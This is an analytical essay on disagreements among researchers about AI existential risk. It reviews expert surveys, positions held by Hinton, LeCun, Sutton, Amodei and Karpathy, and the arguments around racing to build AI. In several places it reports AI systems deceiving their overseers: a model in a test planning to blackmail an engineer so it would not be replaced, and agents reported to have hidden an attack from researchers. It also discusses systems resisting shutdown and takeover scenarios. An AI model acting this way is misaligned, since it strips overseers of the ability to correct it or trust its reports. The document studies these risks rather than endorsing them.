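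The median is the middle researcher's estimate. The mean is the risk a person would accept if they picked one of the nine at random and believed what that researcher said. A government that wanted to give every expert equal weight would have some reason to use 16%, though more than half of that figure comes from one person. Neither number shows the spread, and "researchers think there is a 5% chance" is a poor description of a group whose estimates range from 0% to 80%.

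Some researchers object to the survey questions. AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 people to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined after reading the questions, complaining that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". O’Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters, because they think it hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

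AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who completed the survey was asked two of four questions about outcomes like extinction, and that three of the four produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. The one that produced 10% asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be likelier than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the median for the narrower outcome was twice the median for the broader one, probably because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

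The wording of the question changed the forecast dates by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about the full automation of every occupation, it gave a 50% chance by 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

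The 5% median is more stable than that, but isn't necessarily accurate. Some respondents may write "5%" for anything they consider unlikely but can't rule out, which would produce the same median however AI Impacts phrased the question.

### Who answers

Most researchers who receive these invitations ignore them.

| Study | Year of answers | People invited | People in the results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
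| O’Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 14% |
| Field, survey | Published 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| Field and colleagues, interviews | 2025 | 182 | 25 | 14% |

O’Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, including those who gave up.

A low response rate distorts a survey's result if people's reasons for not answering are connected with their opinions, but not if they are just busy. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are very worried about AI, and that a fifth of them answer but only a tenth of the others do. The survey then collects 40 replies from very worried researchers and 80 from the rest, so the very worried make up a third of the sample but only a fifth of all the researchers. Dietterich's refusal is an example of how a sceptic can drop out.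 The bias could also run the other way, if worried researchers at secretive companies feel less free to reply.

A public event on AI risk at Harvard was an extreme case of self-selection. Before it began, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts extinction question. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to the changed wording and two more years of AI progress.

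### Opinion before ChatGPT

In February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT appeared, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and chose the other five individually. Gates also took more care than most to limit self-selection. Gates (2022) explained in a talk that June that the invitation didn't mention the risks of advanced AI, so that people with strong views on them would not be the most likely to accept.

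Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked about the person's hopes and worries about AI, then asked when they expected AGI, which Gates described as a system with the cognitive abilities to be a chief executive. Gates then presented two arguments that AI could be dangerous. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off, since a system that is off can't achieve its goals. Gates recorded each response and often argued back.

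Gates's team later labelled the themes in all the transcripts. Three-quarters of the researchers thought AGI would arrive eventually, and 22% thought it never would. About a quarter of everyone interviewed (32% of those who expected AGI) thought it might come within fifty years. Some 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

The researchers were divided on both arguments. The most common objections to the first were that ordinary progress in AI would solve the problem, or that developers would test systems and fix the faults before release. Some pointed out that people aren't aligned with one another either. Gates answered that people at least share a biology and much of their culture, and that few have as much power as an advanced AI might.

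Researchers responded to the second argument by saying that nobody would design a system with such an incentive, or that human overseers or other AI systems would stop it. Gates doubted that people could reliably supervise a machine that reasons better than they do and might deceive them. Seventeen researchers were more worried about people misusing AI, and eleven thought other threats to humanity were worse. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, so nuclear war was on people's minds.

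Gates conceded in the June talk that no existing system resisted being switched off. The researchers were therefore judging a prediction about systems that did not yet exist, and many had never thought fifty years ahead. AI systems have since used deception and blackmail in tests, as Amodei noted. This doesn't refute the researchers who trusted in testing, since the tests did find the problem. But anyone who makes the same objection now has to explain why the fixes will keep up.

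Five or six months after the interviews, 51% of those who responded to a follow-up said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), a collection of the first eleven interviews, Gates suspects that the relationship between interviewer and researcher affects how open people are, regardless of how good the arguments are. Most of the people Gates interviewed were men, and most were senior graduate students in the United States or Europe. Thirteen of 55 showed some interest in working on alignment, but Gates had tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments.

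### Tools and agents

Differing technical expectations help to explain these disagreements. Field surveyed 111 experts about the beliefs behind them, asking respondents to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People who thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI and that catastrophic risks are overstated, an outlook Field calls "AI as controllable tool". Those with the opposite outlook, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted AGI to come later.

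These are tendencies, and many respondents don't fit neatly into either. The average rating for "tools without their own goals" was 3.06, almost exactly neutral. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since those shares total more than 100%, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still think researchers should take it seriously.

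The professions differed most over whether the risks are overstated. The average score was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among the handful of safety researchers.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem by name, and 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew that term well thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

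The evidence that ignorance causes this skepticism is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field had each respondent read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about powerful technology, and their views barely changed. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a clear explanation by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, should have had more effect, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

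### Disagreement among the worried

Specialists who know the safety literature well also disagree with one another. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted some version of the best-known story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected that story.

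One of the two, Alex Turner, argued that the story depends on an outdated picture of AI as a genie that takes every wish too literally. Someone can ask a language model for a small program in a few words and usually get what they had in mind. Turner still thought AI could take over, but on a person's orders. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and was more afraid of permanent, extreme inequality, which she put at around 5%. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running an economy that no longer needs people, with people confined to something like a wildlife preserve. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that don't follow social and legal rules would destroy the trust that banks, courts and schools depend on.

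The specialists' different fears led them to incompatible remedies. Belrose wanted developers to publish powerful models openly so that an elite couldn't monopolise them, while another specialist saw the misuse of open models as an existential threat in itself. Seven wanted regulation, but two said they weren't enthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI development. Turner would have liked a slower natural pace, but opposed calls for a pause as a panicked response to baseless theories.

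The specialists also disagreed about research. Six favoured mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal parts to work out what the network is doing, and two spoke against it. Hubinger argued that no other method could completely rule out deception by an AI system. When asked about the safety movement's mistakes, some specialists mentioned its support for leading AGI companies, which they thought had contributed to a race, and others mentioned its advocacy of a pause they considered unhelpful.

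McLean warns against reading these counts as votes, because not every subject came up in every interview. Seven people endorsed regulation, for example, but the other ten did not necessarily oppose it. The sample also lacks some of the most pessimistic researchers. McLean approached staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders later wrote the book that the If Anyone Builds It website accompanies, but none were available. Several participants criticised the institute, so its absence probably made the specialists look less divided than they are.

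## How technical expectations shape views of the danger

The argument that worried developers share has five premises. Few of them set it out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Present methods, with more computing power and some improvements, will produce AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work.
2. AI will speed up AI research, so the later stages will come quickly.
3. Such systems will act as agents, with aims of their own besides the tasks people give them.
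4. Developers cannot yet set those aims reliably, or check what they are.
5. Once such a system exists, people may be unable to correct a mistake.

Together, these premises imply that people could permanently lose control to AI. A developer needs to reject only one of them to be unworried, so two developers may be unworried for entirely different reasons. The second premise mostly affects when the danger would arise. Someone who rejects the first may only have reason to expect the danger later, since a different method could still produce the same kind of system.

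### Hinton and the advantage of being digital

Geoffrey Hinton came to accept the first premise late. In May 2023 he said he had "suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, Fortune (2023) reported. Until then he believed that AI would get smarter by working more like a brain, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*. At Google he was trying to design language models for analog hardware, which would use much less power. That work made him realise what digital models can do that brains can't, he says in an interview excerpted in the online notes *Geoffrey Hinton*.

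A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. Because digital hardware is exact, thousands of machines can run the same network with the same strengths. Each copy reads different data and calculates how its connections should change, and then all the copies apply the average of those changes. If a thousand copies each read a thousand different medical reports, every copy benefits from a million reports. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. Hinton told a conference that month that teaching someone else quantum mechanics is "a long, painful process" (Brown covered the talk in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

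Hinton also compared the size of chatbots and human brains in an interview with the television journalist Scott Pelley. The biggest chatbots then had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet they held far more knowledge than any person. Hinton said this suggests a "much better way of getting knowledge into those connections", in an exchange that Digital Scholarship reproduces.

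That argument is weaker than the one about copying, for a reason Hinton has since given. In Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton explains that a person lives for only about two billion seconds, and so has few experiences but plenty of connections. A language model has trillions of examples and must fit them into far fewer connections. The two are solving different problems, and a chatbot that knows more because it has read far more isn't necessarily the better learner. The copying argument still holds, because a thousand mediocre readers who can merge everything they have read will know more than one excellent reader.

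Hinton also told Mounk that making models bigger continues to improve them, though data and computing power may run short. He thinks AI can partly overcome the shortage of data by producing its own. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, already does this and needs no human games to learn from. One of its neural networks judges chess positions and another suggests moves. The program plays out many continuations of a suggested move, and if they tend to end badly, it adjusts the network that suggested it. In 2025, Hinton expected the same approach to work in mathematics, where a system can make a conjecture and then try to prove it. The mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues describe suggest he was right.

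None of this shows that a very knowledgeable system would want anything. Hinton's discovery about digital learning supports the first premise. It also supports the second, because copies of a digital system can divide up research as well, but his fear of extinction depends on the other three.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun rejects the first premise, but he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match people in every domain. He explained the technical reasons to James Manyika, a senior Google executive, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

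A language model predicts the next word by giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary, which is manageable because the vocabulary is finite. Predicting the next frame of a video in the same way is hopeless. Even for a small black-and-white picture of 1,000 by 1,000 dots, with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible versions is about 2.4 million digits long. LeCun proposes to stop predicting details, just as the law that relates a gas's pressure to its temperature works because it ignores the position of every molecule. In his alternative architecture, JEPA, a network learns to turn a video into an abstract summary and to predict the next summary instead of the next picture.

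He hopes to build "world models" this way. Given the state of the world and an action, a world model predicts the state that follows. A system could then plan by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal state. LeCun says a pure language model doesn't search, since it just produces one word after another. Trainers can teach it good answers to common questions, but they will always miss some unusual ones, and it may answer those with nonsense.

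LeCun also disputes the idea that people learn from very little experience, a conclusion Hinton reaches by counting separate examples. LeCun counts bytes instead. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports his estimate that all the public text on the internet comes to roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, about as much data as reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. He concludes that text is a poor substitute for seeing.

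Manyika pointed out that newer systems do search, by generating many candidate answers and picking the best. LeCun replied that this is "a very primitive form" of what he means. At a meeting in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that current AI merely reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The exception is consistent with his theory, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, which makes even crude search effective. But AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so this is a large exception for anyone worried about the second premise.

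LeCun has a financial interest in this question. Brown University (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to pursue world models, and that he told an audience there that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". But he held the same opinion when he worked for Meta, and French Tech Journal reports that Meta's turn towards language models in 2025 was one reason he left.

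### How fast AI can improve AI

Dario Amodei accepts the second premise and wrote in January 2026 that the loop had already started. Hinton gave a small example of it that October. He had discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and reported the results in minutes. This work would once have taken about a week. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) observes that choosing the idea and interpreting the results still depended on Hinton's decades of experience. Hinton thinks that if models keep improving and begin helping to build their successors, governments may have only a year or two to prepare.

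How much this speeds up research depends on the part that AI can't do. Suppose a project takes ten days, six for running experiments and four for deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI made the experiments instantaneous, the project would still take four days, so speeding up experiments can make it at most two and a half times as fast. An explosion of progress requires AI to take over the other four days of work as well.

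LeCun doubts that AI will direct its own research any time soon. He told Manyika that AI will work like "a staff of diligent research assistants", perhaps cleverer than the scientists directing them, while people go on choosing the questions. Manyika asked whether we should eventually give the best AI systems a direction and let them work on their own. LeCun answered that this would make sense only if the field already had all its main ideas, and he thinks it still needs several conceptual breakthroughs. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that engineering alone will lead to an intelligence explosion. It is less persuasive as a permanent limit, because he gives no reason why a system cleverer than its supervisor could not make those breakthroughs.

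Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving research, expected slower progress for more practical reasons. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away because AI agents could not keep learning on the job, used computers badly, and had been little help to him with unusual code. He also described the "march of nines" he had seen in self-driving cars, in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%.

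Impressive demonstrations can be years ahead of useful products because errors compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a twenty-step task without error only 12% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98%. If each tenfold cut in the error rate took two years, the agent would need four years to go from nearly useless to dependable.

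Agents became good at programming, the skill that matters most for the second premise, within months of this forecast and sooner than Karpathy had expected. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December and had basically worked since. The next month he published a project in which an agent, working by itself, ran experiments on a small language model and kept the changes that improved it. This doesn't settle his estimate for AGI as a whole, since many jobs have nothing like a program's automatic tests.

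Karpathy expected slow progress but was still somewhat worried. He told Patel that people might gradually lose both control and understanding as they handed more over to systems that few of them could follow. Such a loss might be as hard to reverse if it happened over twenty years as if it happened over two.

### Whose aims the agents follow

Hinton supports the third premise by arguing that an AI can form subgoals on its own. In an interview for One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he gives the example of an AI with the goal of getting from Britain to North America, which can work out that it needs to get to an airport. Some subgoals help with almost any goal, and in 2023 he named control as one of them. A system could therefore seek power even if no one had made power its goal.

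*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports a case that Hinton worked through in September 2026. People ask an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one realises that the people who asked wanted a better world to live in, so they can't have meant that. Greater intelligence therefore makes this mistake less likely. But Hinton thinks that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control because that would be the easiest way to get things done. He also thinks that present systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal they have.

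Amodei accepts that AI could turn against people, but *The Adolescence of Technology* rejects the simplest version of the theory, in which a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. It argues that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the number of goals makes no difference, since a superintelligence that pursues paperclips and staples is as dangerous as one that pursues only paperclips. Yudkowsky is right about the number, but the kind of motive matters. If one of the humanlike motives is a strong reluctance to harm people, and it survives as the system becomes more capable, the systems Amodei describes would be much safer.

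In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton told the *Atlantic* that the agents had instructions to find out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked out how to collaborate and conspired to deceive the human researchers about what they had done. In an October interview that Constantin covered, he said people used to dismiss rogue agents talking to one another as science fiction.

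LeCun has "zero concerns" about the same events. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In his view, the sandboxes (sealed test environments) that were supposed to contain the agents were leaky and badly designed.

Both descriptions fit the attack fairly well. People supplied the goal, as LeCun says, and Hinton's account doesn't require the agents to have had any other. But a leaky sandbox explains only how the agents got out. It doesn't explain why they hid what they were doing, which nobody had asked them to do. Concealment is the sort of subgoal Hinton's theory predicts. The incident therefore supports a modest version of the third premise, in which agents choose harmful means to achieve the goals people give them. It is much weaker evidence that they will develop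 goals of their own.

### Setting an aim, and checking it

Because developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour, they can't correct a bad aim by changing a few lines of code. Hinton told One Decision that developers' control over a neural network is more like a parent's over a child. Raising a child works best when parents set a good example, he said, but chatbots learn from everything on the web, including the diaries of serial killers.

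Checking what AI systems are planning could also become harder. When Hinton gave the interview in July 2025, models that reasoned step by step did so in English, so researchers could read their reasoning. In one test, a model learned from an engineer's emails that he planned to replace it and that he was having an affair, and it came up with a plan to blackmail him. Hinton would not be surprised if AI systems developed a private language for thinking, in which case nobody could read such a plan.

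LeCun agrees with much of this about language models, and regards it as another reason to build a different kind of system. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said he wants systems that are "controllable and safe by design", rather than made safe by fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a finished model's behaviour. Developers would give such a system a fixed objective and a set of guardrails, and it would consider only plans that satisfy both.

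A delivery robot built this way might have the objective of bringing a parcel to the door quickly and a guardrail against touching anyone on the way. Its world model would predict what happens on each route, and the robot would discard any route on which it would hit someone. The advantage over fine-tuning is that an engineer can read the rule, and it applies to every plan, including plans for streets the robot has never seen.

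However, the robot can test only its predictions against the rule. If its world model fails to predict the child behind a parked car, the plan passes and the robot hits the child. "Don't touch anyone" is also unusually easy to write down, while no one knows how to write "don't harm society" in a form a computer can test. And LeCun's robot is more of an agent than a chatbot is, since it searches for whatever actions will achieve its objective. The better it searches, the more gaps in the guardrails it will find. Hinton's carbon dioxide machine also has a fixed objective. LeCun's design might turn out to be safer than language models, but his argument for it depends on people writing good objectives, which is the problem the fourth premise describes.

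In Seoul, LeCun also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. That is hard to reconcile with his comment to Manyika that fine-tuning always leaves some questions uncovered. Perhaps he means that fine-tuning is good enough for today's models, which he doesn't think are smart enough to control anyone.

### Must alignment work the first time?

The fifth premise divides even people who accept the other four. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for releasing less powerful systems first and learning from them, so that the company seldom has only one chance to get something right. On this view, alignment improves with each model, much as aircraft became safer as engineers learned from crashes. Yudkowsky has long argued that this approach stops working when it matters most. Developers can survive and fix the failures of a system that is too weak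 to take control. But he says no earlier test can reproduce the situation they will face with the first system strong enough to take control, and they will have to get it right on the first try.

Suppose a line of models has a hundred faults, of which ninety-five show up in weak models and five appear only when a system could get away with acting on them. Testing weak models can eliminate the ninety-five, but more of the same testing will still leave the five. Whether someone trusts trial and error therefore depends on whether they think such hidden faults exist and, if so, whether repairs for the visible faults would also remove them. Researchers could get some evidence by developing a repair on one generation of models and checking whether it works unchanged on the next.

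Hinton sees two problems with relying on an off switch to correct a powerful AI system. A system more intelligent than its operators could persuade them not to press it, and it might interfere with the mechanism, especially if it already ran the data centres. He is more hopeful about using AI to control AI. The best-funded developers would build powerful benevolent systems to restrain malicious ones, though they would first have to make those systems benevolent.

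LeCun replies that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. He said in Seoul that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Gradual improvement would help, because developers could learn from each generation much of what they need for the next. How much it helps depends on how many failures they can investigate before the next generation arrives. If an investigation takes four months and a new generation arrives every year, developers can complete three in a row. If automated research shortened the interval to two months, the next generation would arrive before they had finished investigating the last. The second premise matters most here, and it helps explain why, by September 2026, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down.

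Trial and error worked for OpenAI that summer, though not very well. Ma reports that the company added safeguards after the July attack, then in September disclosed more hacks, some of which had happened after the safeguards were in place. The first repair failed, but the company found the later failures and could try again. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable", and better sandboxes probably would have stopped these. It is harder to be confident about failures nobody has found, because the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

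In November, Hinton warned that an AI "Chernobyl" was coming (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). Chernobyl was a terrible accident, but engineers were still alive afterwards to change the reactors. If AI's first great disaster is similar, the people who believe in trial and error will have been right that engineers can learn from failures, though the disaster might do more harm than they would have accepted.

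### Sutton and the welcome successor

Richard Sutton shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Like LeCun, he thinks language models are the wrong path, because they imitate what people say and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. He still expects AI to take over from humanity eventually, but this doesn't alarm him.

Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that succession by AI, or by technologically enhanced people, is inevitable. He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity or can decide for everyone what happens, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to acquire resources and power over time. He encourages people to see succession as a proud step in the history of the universe, from things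 that copy themselves to things that are designed.

Hinton's forecast can sound almost the same as Sutton's. In 2023, Hinton said that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", but he meant it as a warning, whereas Sutton welcomed the prospect. No experiment on neural networks could settle that disagreement, because it is about what is worth preserving. Sutton made this point to Patel, saying that people who think the world is in good shape will be suspicious of change, and that he thinks it is in rather bad shape.

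The first step of Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable has a gap, because preventing something doesn't require a single world authority. Hinton points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war at the height of the Cold War, and thinks countries could cooperate in the same way to stop AI taking over. Even if succession were inevitable, not every successor would be welcome. Sutton compares AI to children, whose parents may try to teach them good values without dictating their lives. If the fourth premise is true, developers don't know how to give AI good values, and humanity's successor could be a machine whose only goal concerns carbon dioxide.

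### Does outlook drive concern?

So far this section has treated technical beliefs as the cause of worry, but worry could instead shape the beliefs. People may find it easier to believe that off switches will fail if they are frightened, or that they will work if they love building things.

Field's survey contains some relevant figures. The last three columns give each group's average agreement, out of 5.

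| Statement | Experts agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AI will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

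The handful of safety researchers in the sample differ most from the others on whether people could turn the system off, and hardly at all on whether such drives will emerge. If this pattern holds in a larger sample, views on the fifth premise distinguish the worried from everyone else better than views on the third.

Field also asked when people should build AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the off switch 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never built rated it 1.8. What people want has no bearing on whether a switch will work, so the link could mean that their wishes influence their beliefs. But anyone who distrusts the switch has good reason not to want AGI, so the influence could also go the other way.

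Individual histories give a little evidence about whether the technical opinion or the alarm came first. Hinton says his technical opinion changed first and his alarm followed, after a long career spent hoping that neural networks would succeed. LeCun believes that many of his opponents became alarmed first. He told Forlini that people in AI safety usually have an agenda to push, and named effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, many of whose members give priority to AI risk. Some of them may have picked up both the worry and the technical forecast from the same friends. That would explain only why they believe the forecast, and LeCun still needs his technical arguments to show that it is wrong.

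LeCun's case suggests that technical views alone don't determine how worried someone is. He and Sutton both reject language models and expect machines to surpass people, but LeCun expects people to remain in charge, while Sutton doesn't mind if they don't. Hinton disagrees with both about language models but shares Sutton's expectation that people may not stay in charge.

A better test would follow the same researchers over time. Investigators could ask them how likely an agent is to deceive its developers within a year, and what they would conclude if one did, then ask again after an event like the Hugging Face attack. If outlook drives concern, researchers who were surprised by the event should become more worried, including those who had wanted AGI soon. If the influence runs the other way, researchers should see the event as confirming what they already thought, whether or not they had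 wanted AGI soon.

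## Why developers build what they say may be dangerous

Most developers who say they fear AI go on building it. In September 2026, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, attributed this to commercial incentives and to developers' belief that they are racing against less responsible people who would misuse the technology or build it less safely. The belief about rivals is part of an argument that anyone can examine, but commercial incentives are one of several motives that could keep people building even if that argument were bad.

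A developer who expects no catastrophe needs no special reason to build AI. For one who does, the case for taking part runs roughly like this:

1. Other companies or countries will build powerful AI whatever any one developer decides.
2. The outcome will be safer if a careful developer is among the leaders.
3. A careful developer can join the leaders without speeding up the race so much that it does more harm than good.
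4. The benefits of powerful AI are too large to give up.

The race argument holds that stopping alone achieves nothing because less careful developers would carry on. Its core claim, that rivals will go ahead, explains why a developer might not bother to stop, but it justifies joining the race only if the claims about care and speed are also true.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei has developed the most extensive argument for building AI despite its dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave authoritarian states to build it, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" is to succeed commercially while building carefully, so that AI companies start to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top.

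Amodei explained the mechanism in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, a long November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. His main example is mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic had a team working on it for three or four years when it had no commercial use, and published the results. Researchers choosing between employers liked this, and Amodei told new recruits to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down. Rivals then set up interpretability teams of their own, some because the work inspired them and some because they didn't want to look less responsible. Anthropic lost its advantage and had to find another good practice to lead with, which Amodei considers a success. Everyone loses in a race to the bottom, whoever wins it, and he thinks it wouldn't matter who won a race to the top either.

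This theory explains why a cautious company would want to sell a great deal of AI, since rivals copy a company that is doing well and have no reason to copy one that has fallen behind. Amodei told Fridman that it is "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision, and that people who disagree with their employer should leave and show that their own way works.

A safety practice spreads through a race to the top only if it brings a company more in recruits, customers and reputation than it costs. An interpretability team is cheap by industry standards and helps with hiring. Holding back a company's best model for a year could cost billions of dollars, and any rival that didn't do the same would pick up the customers. So the race to the top should work well for inexpensive safety measures and badly for expensive ones, which may be the measures that matter. Amodei now wants governments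 to help companies coordinate their pace, which suggests that he doesn't expect a good example to be enough.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example has influenced its rivals so far. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, points out that rivals' safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's, but that regulatory pressure on all of the companies could also explain this. Amodei's view that the example works is better supported by frameworks that rivals published before any government asked for one than by those published afterwards.

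Jensen Huang has said Amodei believes AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" in Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). The race to the top does need other companies to copy Anthropic. But a company can want rivals and still think it has to be one of the leaders because the others can't be trusted, which is closer to what former staff describe.

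### Will rivals build it anyway?

Critics of the race argument say that AI companies' predictions about one another may be partly self-fulfilling. Suppose three companies would each prefer to stop development, but only if the other two also stopped. Each expects the others to continue, so it continues too. All three predictions come true, and each company can cite the other two as proof that it was right.

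Some evidence suggests that people inside the companies make that prediction too readily. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Big Technology that the strangest thing about the early days was "how inevitable so much of it felt to people on the inside". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pushing ahead.

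Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, gives the best reply in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), where he explains why he joined. He notes that some developers say they are willing to push ahead whatever anyone else does. If one of the three companies in the example is like that, the other two can't end the race by stopping, even if they sincerely want to.

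The argument that rivals would build superintelligence anyway is a good reply to people who want one company to shut down by itself. It is a much weaker reply to people who want an agreement, and Carlsmith himself says that coordinated and enforced restraint is the clear solution in principle. The argument also leaves out timing. If rivals would have reached superintelligence in 2035 without a certain company but reach it in 2032 with it, the prediction was correct, but the company still helped bring superintelligence three years sooner.

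### Care under commercial pressure

One reason for a careful developer to be at the frontier, according to Carlsmith, is that a leading company is unusually well placed for work such as studying frightening behaviour in the newest models, sharing the evidence, and lending its authority to regulation. Marks gives another reason, which is that the plan for alignment, insofar as there is one, requires very capable AI. Developers have methods that nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but none that robustly align them, so the plan is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors.

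Sceptics doubt that Anthropic's care will last. Matthew Yglesias, a writer on economics and policy who has advised Amodei on his writing, told Bloomberg Businessweek that Amodei's team deserves credit for good faith, but that "if you're racing, it's hard to be safe" regardless. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need.

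Bloomberg Businessweek also reports an episode that favours Anthropic. In February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff told Amodei the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round at a valuation above $60 billion. The testers offered to work through the nights to finish within 72 hours. Amodei told them they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

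Amodei called even this short delay "painful". The episode is decent evidence that he will accept a small loss to find out whether a model is dangerous, but it can't show what he would have done if the model had been dangerous and the fix had taken a year. Coxon, who had good reason to mention any lapse, told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would later lead people to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. Carlsmith shares this concern and says he doesn't put much trust in plans that need Anthropic to do the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

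### What one more competitor costs

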